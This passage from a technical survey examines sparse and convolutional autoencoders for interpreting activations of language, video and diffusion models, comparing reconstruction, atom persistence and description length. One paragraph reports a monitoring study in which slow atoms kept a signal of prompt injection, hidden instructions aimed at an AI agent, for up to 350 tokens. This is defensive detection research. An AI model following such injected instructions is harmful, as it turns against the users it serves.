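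This is good evidence that the context of a whole document has a lasting effect on the activations, but weaker evidence that the same feature remains present. Feature directions overlap, so a different feature on the same subject can keep the projection high after the original is no longer present.

The researchers also tested whether earlier activations contain information that the SAE missed. They left the SAE unchanged and added each feature's activation from a fixed number of tokens earlier, multiplied by a weight fitted for that feature. On Pythia, activations from the previous token removed 0.89% of the BatchTopK SAE's remaining error, and those from 32 tokens earlier removed 0.22%. On Gemma, the reduction was about 0.40% for the previous token and 0.02% at 16 tokens. Activations from shuffled documents gave no improvement.

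The control shows that the effect is real, but it is very small. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.4% of the error would raise its FVE by only about 0.001. Persistence in the activations does not necessarily help reconstruction, because the current vector often already contains the lasting information, where the encoder can use it. A model that learns its atoms and their persistence together might gain more than this frozen SAE did.

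### Reconstruction and sparsity

All SAEs in the main experiment had 16,384 atoms and an average budget of 20 activations per token, and were trained on about 500 million tokens. The Persistent SAEs used sequences of 256 tokens. A Persistent SAE adds about 22 new activations per token, but its state also holds what remains of earlier ones, so the code its decoder receives has 476 non-zero entries on Pythia and 560 on Gemma.

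The researchers therefore also measured FVE when each decoder could use only the 20 largest entries:

| SAE | Pythia, 20 entries | Pythia, all entries | Gemma, 20 entries | Gemma, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.694 | 0.707 |
| Temporal | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.681 | 0.702 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 0.238 | 0.913 | 0.294 | 0.623 |
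| Persistent | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.689 | 0.725 |

With all entries, the Persistent SAE is about as good as BatchTopK. With 20 entries it is still close on Pythia, but on Gemma it loses 0.036 and falls slightly below both ordinary SAEs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* concludes that the extra entries contribute little to the reconstruction. That is fair for Pythia, but on Gemma their contribution is larger than the difference between most of the methods.

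Temporal Feature Analysis depends on a dense code, so the limit of 20 entries hurts it most. Its low score on Gemma with all entries conflicts with the results in *Priors in Time*, where it matched BatchTopK on the same model after training on twice as many vectors. The comparison between these methods therefore seems to depend heavily on the training set-up.

Longer atoms did not make the code sparser in this comparison. Counting only new activations, as one would for a convolutional code, the Persistent SAE uses about 15% more entries than BatchTopK for nearly the same FVE. This result does not show that the activations contain many events that a fading atom can record with fewer entries than coding each token separately. The Persistent SAE does add few parameters, with only one coefficient per atom, while the attention layer of Temporal Feature Analysis has about a billion parameters at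 this dictionary size.

### How long the atoms last

Training could choose any coefficient up to 0.999, which would mean a half-life of almost 700 tokens. In practice it chose much lower values. This table gives the contributions of an activation of 10 for some of the learned coefficients:

| Coefficient | First token | Second token | Third token | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (median, Pythia-160M) | 8.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
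| 0.46 (95th percentile, Pythia-160M) | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.70 (slowest example shown, Pythia-160M) | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.92 (slowest example shown, Gemma) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 8.1 |

The typical atom on Pythia is close to an ordinary SAE atom, and even at the 95th percentile, an atom's contribution more than halves by the next token. The highest 1% of atoms by coefficient are called "slow" and the lowest 50% "fast". The slow atoms are slow only relative to the others, since an atom whose contribution halves in two tokens covers a phrase rather than a document.

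A few slow atoms still make up much of the state. Between 50% and 70% of its total size at each token comes from earlier tokens, depending on the model. When the total is steady, this share equals the average coefficient, weighted by each atom's strength in the state, so the strongly active atoms are slower than the typical one. But even a weighted average of 0.7 corresponds to a half-life of only about two tokens.

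The short half-lives do not appear to come from the training settings. Starting the coefficients at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 gave almost the same final distribution. Lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.122 to 0.151. The shape of the atoms may be partly responsible, because a high coefficient delays the start of a steady signal as well as its end.

Larger models had slower atoms. From Pythia-160M to Pythia-12B, the median rose from 0.125 to 0.338 and the 95th percentile from 0.445 to 0.622. This may be because the larger models keep track of context for longer, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

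Each atom also needed its own coefficient. When the whole dictionary shared one coefficient, it trained to about 0.04, which almost removes the persistence. With 100 coefficients for arbitrary groups of atoms, the 95th percentile was only about 0.18, because the few atoms that would benefit from a long half-life shared a coefficient with many that would not. When each atom had its own coefficient, atoms with higher learned values also tended to have directions along which the activations persisted longer.

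### What the slow atoms record

In the examples from *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, fast atoms respond to particular strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the SQL command that creates a table, while slow atoms respond to subjects such as cosmology, weather or high-performance cars. Fast atoms are relatively more active at nouns and slow ones at punctuation and conjunctions. This fits earlier findings that models store information about a sentence at its full stop. A slow atom could pick up this information and carry it into the next few tokens.

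To measure how much the slow atoms reveal about the subject, the researchers joined exam questions from different subjects and trained a linear classifier to identify the subject at each token. The next table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They also tried a simpler alternative that keeps the encoder of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and averages its activations over time with the same formula. All results are for Gemma.

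| Code | FVE | AUC, 1% of atoms | AUC, all atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random atoms | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Averaged BatchTopK, λ = 0.9, random atoms | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Averaged BatchTopK, learned λ, slowest atoms | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent, random atoms | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent, slowest atoms | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's atoms (164 atoms) contain nearly as much information about the subject as the entire dictionary. Training used no subject labels, so the coefficients are a useful guide to which atoms follow the subject. Learning coefficients for an already trained SAE did not concentrate the information in this way, so the atoms themselves have to adapt.

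Averaging the ordinary SAE's codes with λ = 0.9 nevertheless gave the best classifier when the classifier could use every atom. The averaged codes reconstruct the activations badly, but detecting the subject doesn't require reconstruction, so one can average an existing SAE's codes for detection and keep the original codes for reconstruction. The Persistent SAE is more useful for producing a short list of atoms to inspect.

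The averaging also explains why the slow atoms look smooth. Their states scored 0.03 on Gemma using Bhalla and colleagues' smoothness measure, where lower is smoother, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. But the activations that feed those states scored 0.26, so they jump more than the ordinary SAE's activations. In a text made from four subjects, the average similarity between two tokens' slow-atom states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the slow atoms' activations, the difference was only 0.03.

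One monitoring study tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Slow atoms kept a clearer signal of the attack than the other codes did, for up to 350 tokens. The averaging therefore helps, but at the half-lives in the examples, the signal must come mostly from new activations, which means that the language model's own activations continue to carry information about the attack.

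### Order within a phrase, or duration

Full atoms and fading atoms describe different events. Suppose the first token of a name adds a direction u and the second adds another direction w. A full atom can record the name with one entry. A dictionary of fading atoms needs one entry for u and another for w, and what remains of u carries over to the second token, where it may not belong. The code still shows that u came before w, but no single atom represents the pair.

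Full atoms, however, are sensitive to extra tokens. An atom for "the old bridge" has a direction for each of three consecutive tokens, so it fits "the old stone bridge" badly. The same happens if a rare name takes three tokens instead of two. The dictionary may therefore need several atoms for the same phrase. A fading atom is less sensitive to an extra token because it only requires the feature to remain present for a while.

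Fading atoms should be better for long-lasting properties, but only if they fade slowly enough. If a topic lasts for 500 tokens and its strength may fall to half before the encoder renews it, an atom with λ = 0.99 would need about eight entries. With λ = 0.9, each entry would last seven tokens, so the topic would need 72 entries, compared with 100 for a full atom covering five tokens. Few of the atoms that training produced fade even as slowly as λ = 0.9.

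*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* includes one test that bears on the choice between the shapes. In the experiment that added earlier activations to a frozen SAE, the researchers also let each feature contribute along the directions of eight other features. A full atom can do this too, because its direction may change from token to token. Adding features with the most similar directions reduced the error more than adding features that often occurred nearby, such as others on the same subject. The researchers had expected the opposite. Features that occurred nearby were only slightly better than random ones that overlapped equally with the original direction.

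This suggests that what carries over from earlier tokens lies mainly along the same direction, as a rank-one atom requires. But the researchers chose the nearby features by counting occurrences within 16 tokens on either side, without regard to order. They could have missed a pair such as u and w, where w regularly comes exactly one token after u. To find such pairs, one would have to choose the features by what follows at each distance, or train full and rank-one convolutional atoms on the same activations with the same number of code entries.

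## Video and diffusion models: activations with space and time axes

A video adds a time axis to the height and width of a picture, so each activation vector has neighbours in the previous and next frames as well as in its own. Most objects stay in view for many frames, which gives a convolutional dictionary more repetition to use than a still picture does. Image diffusion models have a different kind of time axis because they produce a picture in a series of steps, and the same layer processes every position again at each step.

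### Video coded one patch at a time

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and VideoMAE. DINOv2 is an image model and processes each frame separately, so a 16-frame clip gives 16 × 256 activation vectors of 768 channels, one for each patch in each frame. VideoMAE was trained on video and gives 8 × 196 vectors per clip. Most of the tests used Something-Something v2, a dataset of clips of hands pushing, dropping or holding objects, sorted into 174 types of action.

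The basic SAE had 6,144 atoms and kept exactly 64 of them for each vector, so a DINOv2 clip takes 262,144 code entries. Temporal coherence was measured as the correlation between an atom's or channel's activations in one frame and those in the next. It averaged 0.435 for DINOv2's own channels and 0.277 for the SAE's atoms, 95% of which were below 0.3. For example, an atom for a hand pushing an object might be active in the third frame, inactive in the fourth and active again in the sixth.

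Dokme and Vishwanath attribute this flicker to TopK. Suppose k = 2 and three atoms score 3.0, 1.1 and 1.0 in one frame and 3.0, 1.0 and 1.1 in the next. The second atom's weight drops from 1.1 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 1.1, so a change of 0.1 in each atom's score changes its weight by 1.1. Higher coherence isn't always better, though, because an atom for a hand should switch off in a patch when the hand leaves it.

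Smoothing the finished code with a moving average didn't raise its coherence, which stayed at 0.280 with one setting and fell to 0.210 with another. This is odd, since averaging over time normally makes successive values more alike. Smoothing also reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier for identifying the action, from 19.1% to 7.1%.

### Tying neighbouring codes together

The alternative was to change the training loss. Dokme and Vishwanath extended the contrastive loss that Bhalla and colleagues had used for adjacent tokens, and tried three ways of choosing the pairs that should have similar codes:

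- The temporal version pairs each patch with the same patch in the next frame.
- The separate version adds a second loss that pairs each patch with its horizontal neighbour in the same frame.
- The raster version lists the patches row by row and frame by frame, and pairs each one with the next in the list.

The raster version links frames only weakly, because the only pair of patches that spans two frames joins the last patch of one frame to the first patch of the next, and these are at opposite corners of the picture.

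They also combined the losses with a Matryoshka grouping like that of Bhalla and colleagues, again with 20% of the atoms in the high-level group. These are results for DINOv2, always with 64 active atoms per vector, as an average in the Matryoshka versions:

| Code | FVE | Coherence | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard SAE | 0.454 | 0.277 | 19.1% |
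| Temporal | 0.320 | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Separate | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Raster | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Temporal, Matryoshka | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Temporal, Matryoshka, tuned for coherence | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The temporal loss alone loses almost 30% of the FVE for a small gain in coherence. With Matryoshka grouping, the gain is much larger, and one setting exceeds the coherence of DINOv2 itself. None of the five variants in the sweep used the grouping without a contrastive loss, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A stronger contrastive loss generally makes a dictionary more coherent and its reconstruction less accurate. The separate version with a large weight on its losses had the highest action accuracy, 21.3%.

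Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the atoms. As a control, Dokme and Vishwanath fixed the decoder at random directions and trained only the encoder. The classifier reached 19.6% accuracy with this random dictionary and 19.7% with a learned one, although the random dictionary reconstructed the activations much worse. The improvement over DINOv2's own channels therefore doesn't require meaningful atoms.

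Another test zeroed the activations of selected atoms without retraining the classifier. With the temporal SAE, removing the ten atoms that the classifier weighted most lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random atoms had no effect. The temporal loss had concentrated information about the action in a few atoms. But removing the top 100 lowered accuracy only to 16.1%, so the effects of individual atoms are not additive.

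For VideoMAE, the contrastive losses made little difference to action accuracy. Its training on video may already have made its activations coherent enough.

### When the scene moves

Pairing the same patch in successive frames makes sense only if the patch still shows the same thing. Suppose a ball moves one patch to the right between two frames, from column 4 to column 5. The temporal loss rewards similar codes for column 4 in both frames, although the first shows the ball and the second shows the background. It also treats the ball's new patch in column 5 as a negative, a patch whose code should differ. The loss therefore discourages similar codes for the same object as it moves.

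Dokme and Vishwanath acknowledge that the method assumes little movement. This matters less in Something-Something v2, where the cameras are mostly still. On Kinetics-400, which has more camera motion, a classifier using DINOv2's own activations identified 33.3% of actions correctly. Accuracy fell to 28.3% with the standard SAE and recovered only to 30.5% with the temporal loss. They consider camera motion the most likely reason for the remaining gap but did not test this. Optical flow, which estimates how each part of a picture moves between frames, could supply better pairs, but the method would then depend on a second model.

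A convolutional atom could describe the ball's movement directly. It would have a direction u in one patch of its first frame, one patch to the right in its second, and another patch to the right in its third. A single code entry would then record three frames of movement, and the atom could start at any patch and in any frame. The atom would still be rank-one, with a profile that is diagonal in space and time.

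Each such atom is specific to one velocity. If objects can move by at most one patch per frame horizontally and vertically, each pattern needs nine atoms, including one for no movement. With up to two patches per frame, it needs 25. A full atom of 3 frames × 3 × 3 patches has 20,736 numbers, while the rank-one version has 795, so the restriction would make it more practical to cover many velocities. The saving in code entries also depends on the network. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so movement shows only in the arrangement of its vectors. A video model can encode "moving right" in a single vector, which an atom of extent one can represent.

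*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) finds concepts in video transformers that extend over space and time, some of which correspond to objects. This gives some reason to expect patterns across frames, but nobody appears to have fitted convolutional atoms with moving patterns to video activations.

The closest test is *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method meant to stop video generators from producing nudity or the faces of particular people. Its SAE applies two-dimensional convolutions to each frame separately, so no atom extends from one frame to the next. For each frame, it ranks the code maps by their highest value and keeps the top maps whole. One group of atoms encodes the background, and a separate loss discourages that group's code from changing between frames.

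Versions of the SAE were compared on the video generator HunyuanVideo by how often a detector still found nudity after erasure and by structural similarity to the original video, where higher is better.

| SAE | Nudity rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 68.1% | – |
| Position-wise | 12.8% | 57.0 |
| Convolutional, one group of atoms | 9.1% | 61.4 |
| Convolutional, separate background atoms | 7.1% | 65.7 |

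The convolutional versions did better, but they also select whole maps instead of separate entries, so the improvement may not come from convolution. In a test with five celebrities, the convolutional atoms assigned to one person had 76% of their activation on that person, compared with 37% for a linear SAE. Training had penalised the convolutional atoms for responding to the wrong person, which probably explains much of the gap.

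Wang and colleagues used the atoms mainly to locate the unwanted content, then steered generation in that region with a different prompt. When they subtracted the atoms' activations instead, the nudity rate was still 51.3%. The results are therefore better evidence that the code maps locate a concept than that the atoms capture everything required to generate it.

### Generation steps as a time axis

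These generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture or video remains, often after 20 to 50 steps. The same network runs at every step, with the current noise level as an additional input. Broad layout usually appears early and fine detail late.

Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, studied how activations change over the denoising steps. They generated 50,000 training pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and recorded one layer's activations at six of the 50 steps. The layer has an 8 × 8 grid and 1,280 channels. For each grid position, they joined the six vectors into one trajectory of 7,680 numbers. In an SAE trained on these trajectories, each atom consists of six vectors, one per recorded step, and one code represents the whole trajectory.

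The difficulty is that much of each activation vector carries over from the step before. Yeung and colleagues therefore fitted a linear predictor for each pair of consecutive recorded steps and kept only the error of the prediction:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where aᵢ is the activation vector at step i after normalisation, and Wᵢ and bᵢ are the fitted weights and offset. The SAE's input consists of the first activation vector and the five errors. The predictors explained 67% of the variance at the later five steps of new pictures. Simply subtracting the previous vector would have accounted for 57%.

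Suppose there is one channel, the predictor multiplies by 0.9, and something new enters at the third recorded step:

| Recorded step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| After subtraction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An atom for the raw trajectory needs nonzero values at four steps, but after the subtraction it needs only one. Running the predictor forwards from that value recovers the full profile 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73. The Persistent SAE's atoms fade in a similar way, but here W is a matrix, so the channel direction can also change from step to step.

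To describe when an atom acts, Yeung and colleagues measured the size of its vector at each of the five transitions between recorded steps. A single transition accounted for at least three fifths of the total squared size in 64% of the atoms, but in only 4% of atoms trained on raw trajectories. However, that measure uses the same predictors that shaped the training. When they measured plain changes between steps instead, the figures were 59% and 37%, so the difference remained but was smaller.

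### Early, middle and late atoms

Yeung and colleagues illustrate three atoms. The early atom has a broad activation map that is strongest at the first step, and the pictures that activate it most have a woman as their main subject. The middle atom appears between the second and third recorded steps and then persists. Its top pictures show house fronts with a lawn or driveway, and in the best example its activation covers the grass. The late atom grows over the last steps and activates on necklaces on display busts.

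The necklace atom is an unusually clear late example. A fixed rule selected eight late atoms as candidates, and the necklace atom was the only one whose six top pictures shared an object. Six of the eight were active mostly at the edges of the picture. Some late atoms may represent textures or adjustments that have no simple name, but these examples don't establish that late atoms are generally interpretable.

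A better test of their timing used 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger. The researchers switched from the first prompt to the second at one of four known steps, then tested whether a classifier could identify the step from the change in the code. Chance accuracy was 25%. The first two columns give FVE, and the last two give the classifier's accuracy with all the atoms and with only five. All the dictionaries used 48 to 60 active atoms per trajectory.

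| Dictionary | Activations | Prediction errors | All atoms | Five atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories after subtraction | 0.47 | 0.31 | 45% | 40% |
| Raw trajectories | 0.58 | 0.18 | 31% | 33% |
| Separate SAE per step, after subtraction | 0.44 | 0.33 | 63% | 42% |
| One SAE shared by all steps | 0.53 | 0.20 | 35% | 32% |

Subtraction helps the code record changes but makes it reconstruct the activations less accurately. The separate SAEs detected the switch most often, but each of their atoms exists at only one step, so the active atoms reveal the step.

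With residualized trajectories, it was also possible to tell when an edit entered without using a classifier. Adding up the profiles of the five atoms whose code entries had changed most gave the right step in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for raw trajectories. The same five-atom approach was hardly better than chance at identifying the type of edit.

### Following one concept through generation

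Training a separate SAE for each step makes it hard to follow a concept from one step to the next, because atom 12 at one step has no built-in connection to any atom at the next. Researchers can match atoms with similar directions afterwards, but if a concept's direction changes between steps, the match fails and the concept seems to disappear.

*TA-SAE* (listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026) describes two further problems that the usual measures of SAE quality miss. In temporal feature absorption, an atom keeps helping reconstruction while its meaning changes. For example, it might represent a round shape early in generation and a wheel later. In temporal feature splitting, the same concept moves from one atom to another.

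The proposed remedy is a single dictionary for all steps, with a learned persistence coefficient for each atom. Training encourages atoms with high persistence to stay stable between neighbouring steps and lets the others change freely. On one layer of the image generator FLUX.1-dev, the paper's abstract reports less absorption and splitting, more stable meanings and no loss of standard SAE quality, but it does not give the size of these effects. The training itself rewards this stability, as it does for the smooth codes of Bhalla and colleagues.

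Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, observed such hand-overs in a dictionary that serves four blocks and all 50 steps of the generator SDXL. In one early block, they compared each concept's five strongest atoms with those at the first step. The overlap fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during generation. Meanwhile, other atoms for the same concepts became active in a later block. This could be splitting, or the generator may really represent a concept such as a train differently when it settles the layout than when it adds detail.

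### Which axes justify reuse at every shift

A convolutional dictionary assumes that a pattern means much the same wherever it starts. One way to check this is to shift the input and see whether the activations shift with it. If an object in a photograph moves by one patch, its activations should move by roughly one patch too. If a clip starts one frame later, DINOv2's activations move by exactly one frame, because it processes each frame separately. Reusing the same pattern at different positions therefore suits the height and width of pictures and the frames of video.

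Yeung and colleagues' results give some direct support for reuse across positions. On a diffusion transformer with 256 patches, they fitted the linear predictors either separately for each patch or once for all patches. The shared predictors explained 43% of the variance in new pictures, compared with 40% for the separate ones, because the separate ones overfitted the training data.

Generation steps can't shift in the same way. Every picture begins as noise at step 1 and is almost finished at step 50, so a given step number is the same stage in every picture. In the prompt-switch experiment, the same change of prompt had much less effect when it came later. At the 90th percentile of pairs, a standard measure of visual difference fell from 0.63 for the earliest switch to 0.04 for the latest. An atom that could start at any step would represent early and late switches as copies of one event.

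Some evidence also favours sharing one dictionary across steps. *One-Step is Enough* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on one-step generation can edit pictures in 4-step and 20-step models without retraining. When Lei and Yao removed the part of their SAE that adjusts to the current step, the overlap between the atoms they found for a concept in different time windows fell only from 0.735 to 0.720. Yeung and colleagues found that after the first 10 to 15 steps, activations differed mainly in scale.

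These results support reusing a channel direction at several steps, which is a weaker assumption than reusing a whole pattern of change. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach, with one dictionary for all steps and an encoder that adjusts to the current step. Yeung and colleagues tested a similar design on the diffusion transformer by switching the object class at one of three steps. With five atoms, a classifier identified the step of the switch in 54% of cases using the TIDE-style SAE and 62% using residualized trajectories, although the two methods reconstructed the activations about equally well. The advantage of residualized trajectories at five atoms disappeared when the classifier could no longer use the overall size of the change.

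A free profile over steps avoids the assumption of reuse while still giving each atom a single identity. For a position p and step i, the model would be

X(p, i) ≈ Σⱼ Σₛ Zⱼ(p − s) Dⱼ(s, i).

The code map Zⱼ has position axes but no step axis, so the steps act as extra channels. An atom can occur anywhere in the picture, and its vectors can differ between steps. Yeung and colleagues fitted this model, with a spatial extent of one, to raw trajectories. For a video generator, p would include the frame as well as height and width.

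The profile also has drawbacks. At 50 steps and 1,280 channels, an atom of extent one has 64,000 numbers, or 1,330 if it keeps a single channel direction and varies only in strength. The profile is specific to one noise schedule and needs adjusting for a model that uses fewer steps. If the same detail enters at step 10 in one picture and step 30 in another, the dictionary needs two atoms for it. Such timing differences may be less common in ordinary generation than in the switching experiment, because the prompt doesn't change halfway, but nobody has compared free profiles with step-shifted atoms on the same activations.

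## Comparing a convolutional dictionary with a standard autoencoder

A full atom of extent eight is equivalent to an atom of extent one when seven of its eight vectors are zero. Except at the edges of the tensor, the best convolutional dictionary therefore fits the activations at least as well as the best position-wise dictionary with the same number of atoms and code entries. This holds even if the activations contain no patterns that span several positions, so a lower error may only reflect the extra parameters in each atom.

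### Parameters

Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 channels, and many of the SAEs described earlier have 16,384 atoms. The table compares decoders of that size with two others matched in number of weights.

| Decoder | Atoms | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Extent one | 16,384 | 37.7 million |
| Full atoms, extent eight | 16,384 | 302.0 million |
| Rank-one atoms, extent eight | 16,384 | 37.9 million |
| Full atoms, extent eight, fewer atoms | 2,048 | 37.7 million |
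| Extent one, more atoms | 131,072 | 302.0 million |

A rank-one atom consists of one direction and a profile of eight numbers, so the dictionary has only 131,072 (0.35%) more weights than the SAE. If the dictionary does much better, the extra weights are unlikely to be the reason.

Full atoms are harder to compare. Reducing their number to 2,048 matches the SAE's weight count but leaves fewer atoms than channels, so the dictionary is no longer overcomplete, as it needs to be to handle superposition. Enlarging the SAE to 131,072 atoms avoids this problem and gives it as many weights as the full convolutional dictionary, though arranged differently. If the convolutional dictionary still beats the larger SAE, that is much stronger evidence that it has found structure in the order of the positions.

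Scoring every atom at one position takes about as many multiplications as there are decoder weights. Training has to store each weight and its gradient, plus two running averages per weight with the usual Adam algorithm. At four bytes per number, an SAE with separate encoder and decoder matrices needs about 1.2 GB, and a full convolutional version with a matching encoder needs 9.7 GB.

### Keeping positions in order

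Researchers usually store activations in a large buffer and draw individual vectors from it at random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a buffer of 10 million tokens in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A buffer of that size would take 46 GB with 2,304 channels and two bytes per number. A batch of 4,096 vectors drawn from it can come from thousands of texts.

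A convolutional dictionary needs neighbouring vectors kept together, so they cannot be shuffled individually as they can for a standard autoencoder. A batch of 4,096 vectors therefore comes from only eight passages of 512 tokens. Because vectors from one passage resemble each other, the batch is less varied and each training step is noisier.

Shuffling short chunks is a compromise, but each chunk needs a margin of extra activation vectors around it. If each atom spans eight positions, the decoder needs codes from 15 starting positions to rebuild a chunk of eight, and a one-pass encoder needs 22 activation vectors to compute those codes. A chunk of 64 positions needs 78 vectors, so lengthening the chunk from eight to 64 reduces the overhead from 175% to 22%. The margin is less exact with pursuit, because choosing an atom outside the chunk can affect which atoms are chosen inside it.

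### Why L0 per position misleads

Suppose a property lasts for ten tokens. An SAE uses ten code entries to represent it, while a convolutional dictionary may need only one, for an atom that spans all ten tokens. The property then adds 1 per position to the SAE's L0 but 0.1 to the convolutional dictionary's. The long atom still contributes a vector at each token, so both methods make ten non-zero contributions to the reconstruction.

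Matching the two methods on L0 can therefore favour the convolutional dictionary. With 20 new entries per position and an extent of eight, up to 160 atom copies contribute to each position, compared with 20 in the SAE. Matching the number of contributions would allow the convolutional dictionary only 2.5 new entries per position, and would not account for each entry setting eight contributions at once. Persistent SAEs have the same problem, so their evaluation included a test limited to 20 decoder entries.

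### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose measuring the description length of a code, the number of bits needed to send it to someone who already has the decoder. If a code has L0 non-zero entries from a dictionary of m atoms, and each weight takes B bits, the length is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ m).

For a public SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 atoms, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per weight, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits, though the comparison favors the SAE because it loses some information. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. Even the lower figure is more than the SAE's 1,405 bits, so this dictionary scores worse, although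 it would rank first on L0 alone.

With 16,384 atoms, an index takes 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. Adding 7 bits for the weight brings each entry to 21 bits, so an SAE with 20 entries per token uses 420 bits per token. The dictionaries in the earlier table differ in size, and the larger ones need longer indices, so fewer of their entries fit in 420 bits.

| Dictionary | Index | Weight | Bits per entry | Entries per token |
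|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 atoms, any extent | 14 | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| 2,048 full atoms, extent eight | 11 | 7 | 18 | 23.3 |
| 131,072 atoms, extent one | 17 | 7 | 24 | 17.5 |

The SAE uses 210 bits to encode the property that lasts ten tokens, while the long atom uses up to 30. This includes 21 bits for the entry itself and up to 9 for its position in a passage of 512 tokens. A convolutional code has to record positions because its entries are occasional, whereas a TopK code has a fixed number of entries per token, so their order shows which token each belongs to.

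Sending the SAE's code more efficiently could also remove most of the difference. The sender could give the atom's index once instead of ten times, along with the starting position, the number of tokens (4 bits) and ten weights, for a total of 14 + 9 + 4 + 70 = 97 bits. If one weight is accurate enough for all ten tokens, the total is 34 bits, almost the same as for the long atom.

Predictable timing can greatly reduce the number of bits needed to record when an atom is active. The earlier atom is active at one token in a hundred and has a 99% chance of staying active at the next token. Recording whether it is on takes an average of 0.081 bits per token if we code each token independently, but only 0.0023 bits, about 35 times less, if we use its state at the previous token. This requires no change to the dictionary. A fair comparison should therefore code the SAE's output in a way that uses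 repetition. Otherwise, we would credit the convolutional atoms with a saving that a better encoding of the SAE's output could provide.

The weights also need a common standard. Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error, train several SAEs that meet it, round their weights as coarsely as that limit allows, and choose the SAE with the shortest code. This matters for long atoms because one weight and a fixed profile cannot match a strength that changes irregularly from token to token. The dictionary would need extra entries to correct the mismatch, and these would be included in a comparison at equal error.

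The decoder also counts toward the description length. At 8 bits per weight, a decoder with full atoms of extent eight takes about 2.1 billion more bits than the SAE's decoder. Over 500 million tokens, this adds 4.2 bits per token, which is small compared with 420 bits. Over one million tokens, it would add more than 2,000 bits per token, far more than the code. Rank-one profiles would add only about one bit per token over the same one million tokens.

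### When a long atom shortens the description

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider two on-off features, A and B, and ask whether a dictionary should have a third atom for A and B together. Their argument also applies when A is a direction at one token and B is another direction at the next token, in which case the third atom spans both positions.

Suppose tokens A and B each occur 10% of the time. If they are independent, they occur together 1% of the time. Two separate atoms then have an average L0 of 0.20 and need 0.94 bits to record which are active. Adding a joint atom lowers L0 to 0.19 but raises the description length to 0.95 bits. If A and B instead occur together 8% of the time, the joint atom lowers L0 to 0.12 and the description length to 0.69 bits. The joint atom lowers L0 in both cases, but it reduces description length only when the association is strong. Training for the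 lowest L0 could therefore produce long atoms for pairs of tokens that occur together by chance.

On handwritten digits, the shortest description came from atoms that looked like pen strokes. Denser codes used small fragments or points, and sparser codes used atoms close to whole digits. Looking for the shortest description could also help choose the extent of convolutional atoms, although a result on digits is weak evidence about a language model's activations.

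### What a person has to inspect

A short code can still be hard to understand, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, meaning that a person can understand each feature separately and combine the explanations. Without it, a person might have to consider how atoms interact, and a dictionary of 16,384 atoms has 134 million pairs, too many to study one by one. Convolutional dictionaries meet this requirement as well as SAEs do, because every copy of an atom only adds its own pattern to the reconstruction.

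A full atom of extent eight takes more work to label than an SAE atom, because a person has to examine eight directions and decide whether they belong together. A rank-one atom has one direction and a profile that fits on a small graph. Reading an SAE's code takes less work than the number of entries suggests, since someone who sees the same atom at ten consecutive tokens needs to look up its label only once. To explain a convolutional dictionary's reconstruction at one token, a person must check entries at up to eight starting positions.

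### Controls for a fair test

The comparison should hold description length equal at a fixed error and include a sparse autoencoder with as many weights as the convolutional dictionary. These controls account for the convolutional dictionary's size, but they don't test whether it uses the order of the positions.

To test that, researchers could extend the shuffling test suggested earlier for temporal crosscoders to whole passages and retrain both methods. They should shuffle the vectors after the language model computes them, because shuffling the words first would change the vectors too. The SAE's result should stay the same, and any advantage the convolutional dictionary keeps must come from pooling information about the passage or from the extra weights. Joining sentences from different documents, as in the control for Persistent SAEs, would separate the effect of order within a sentence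 from the effect of the document's subject.

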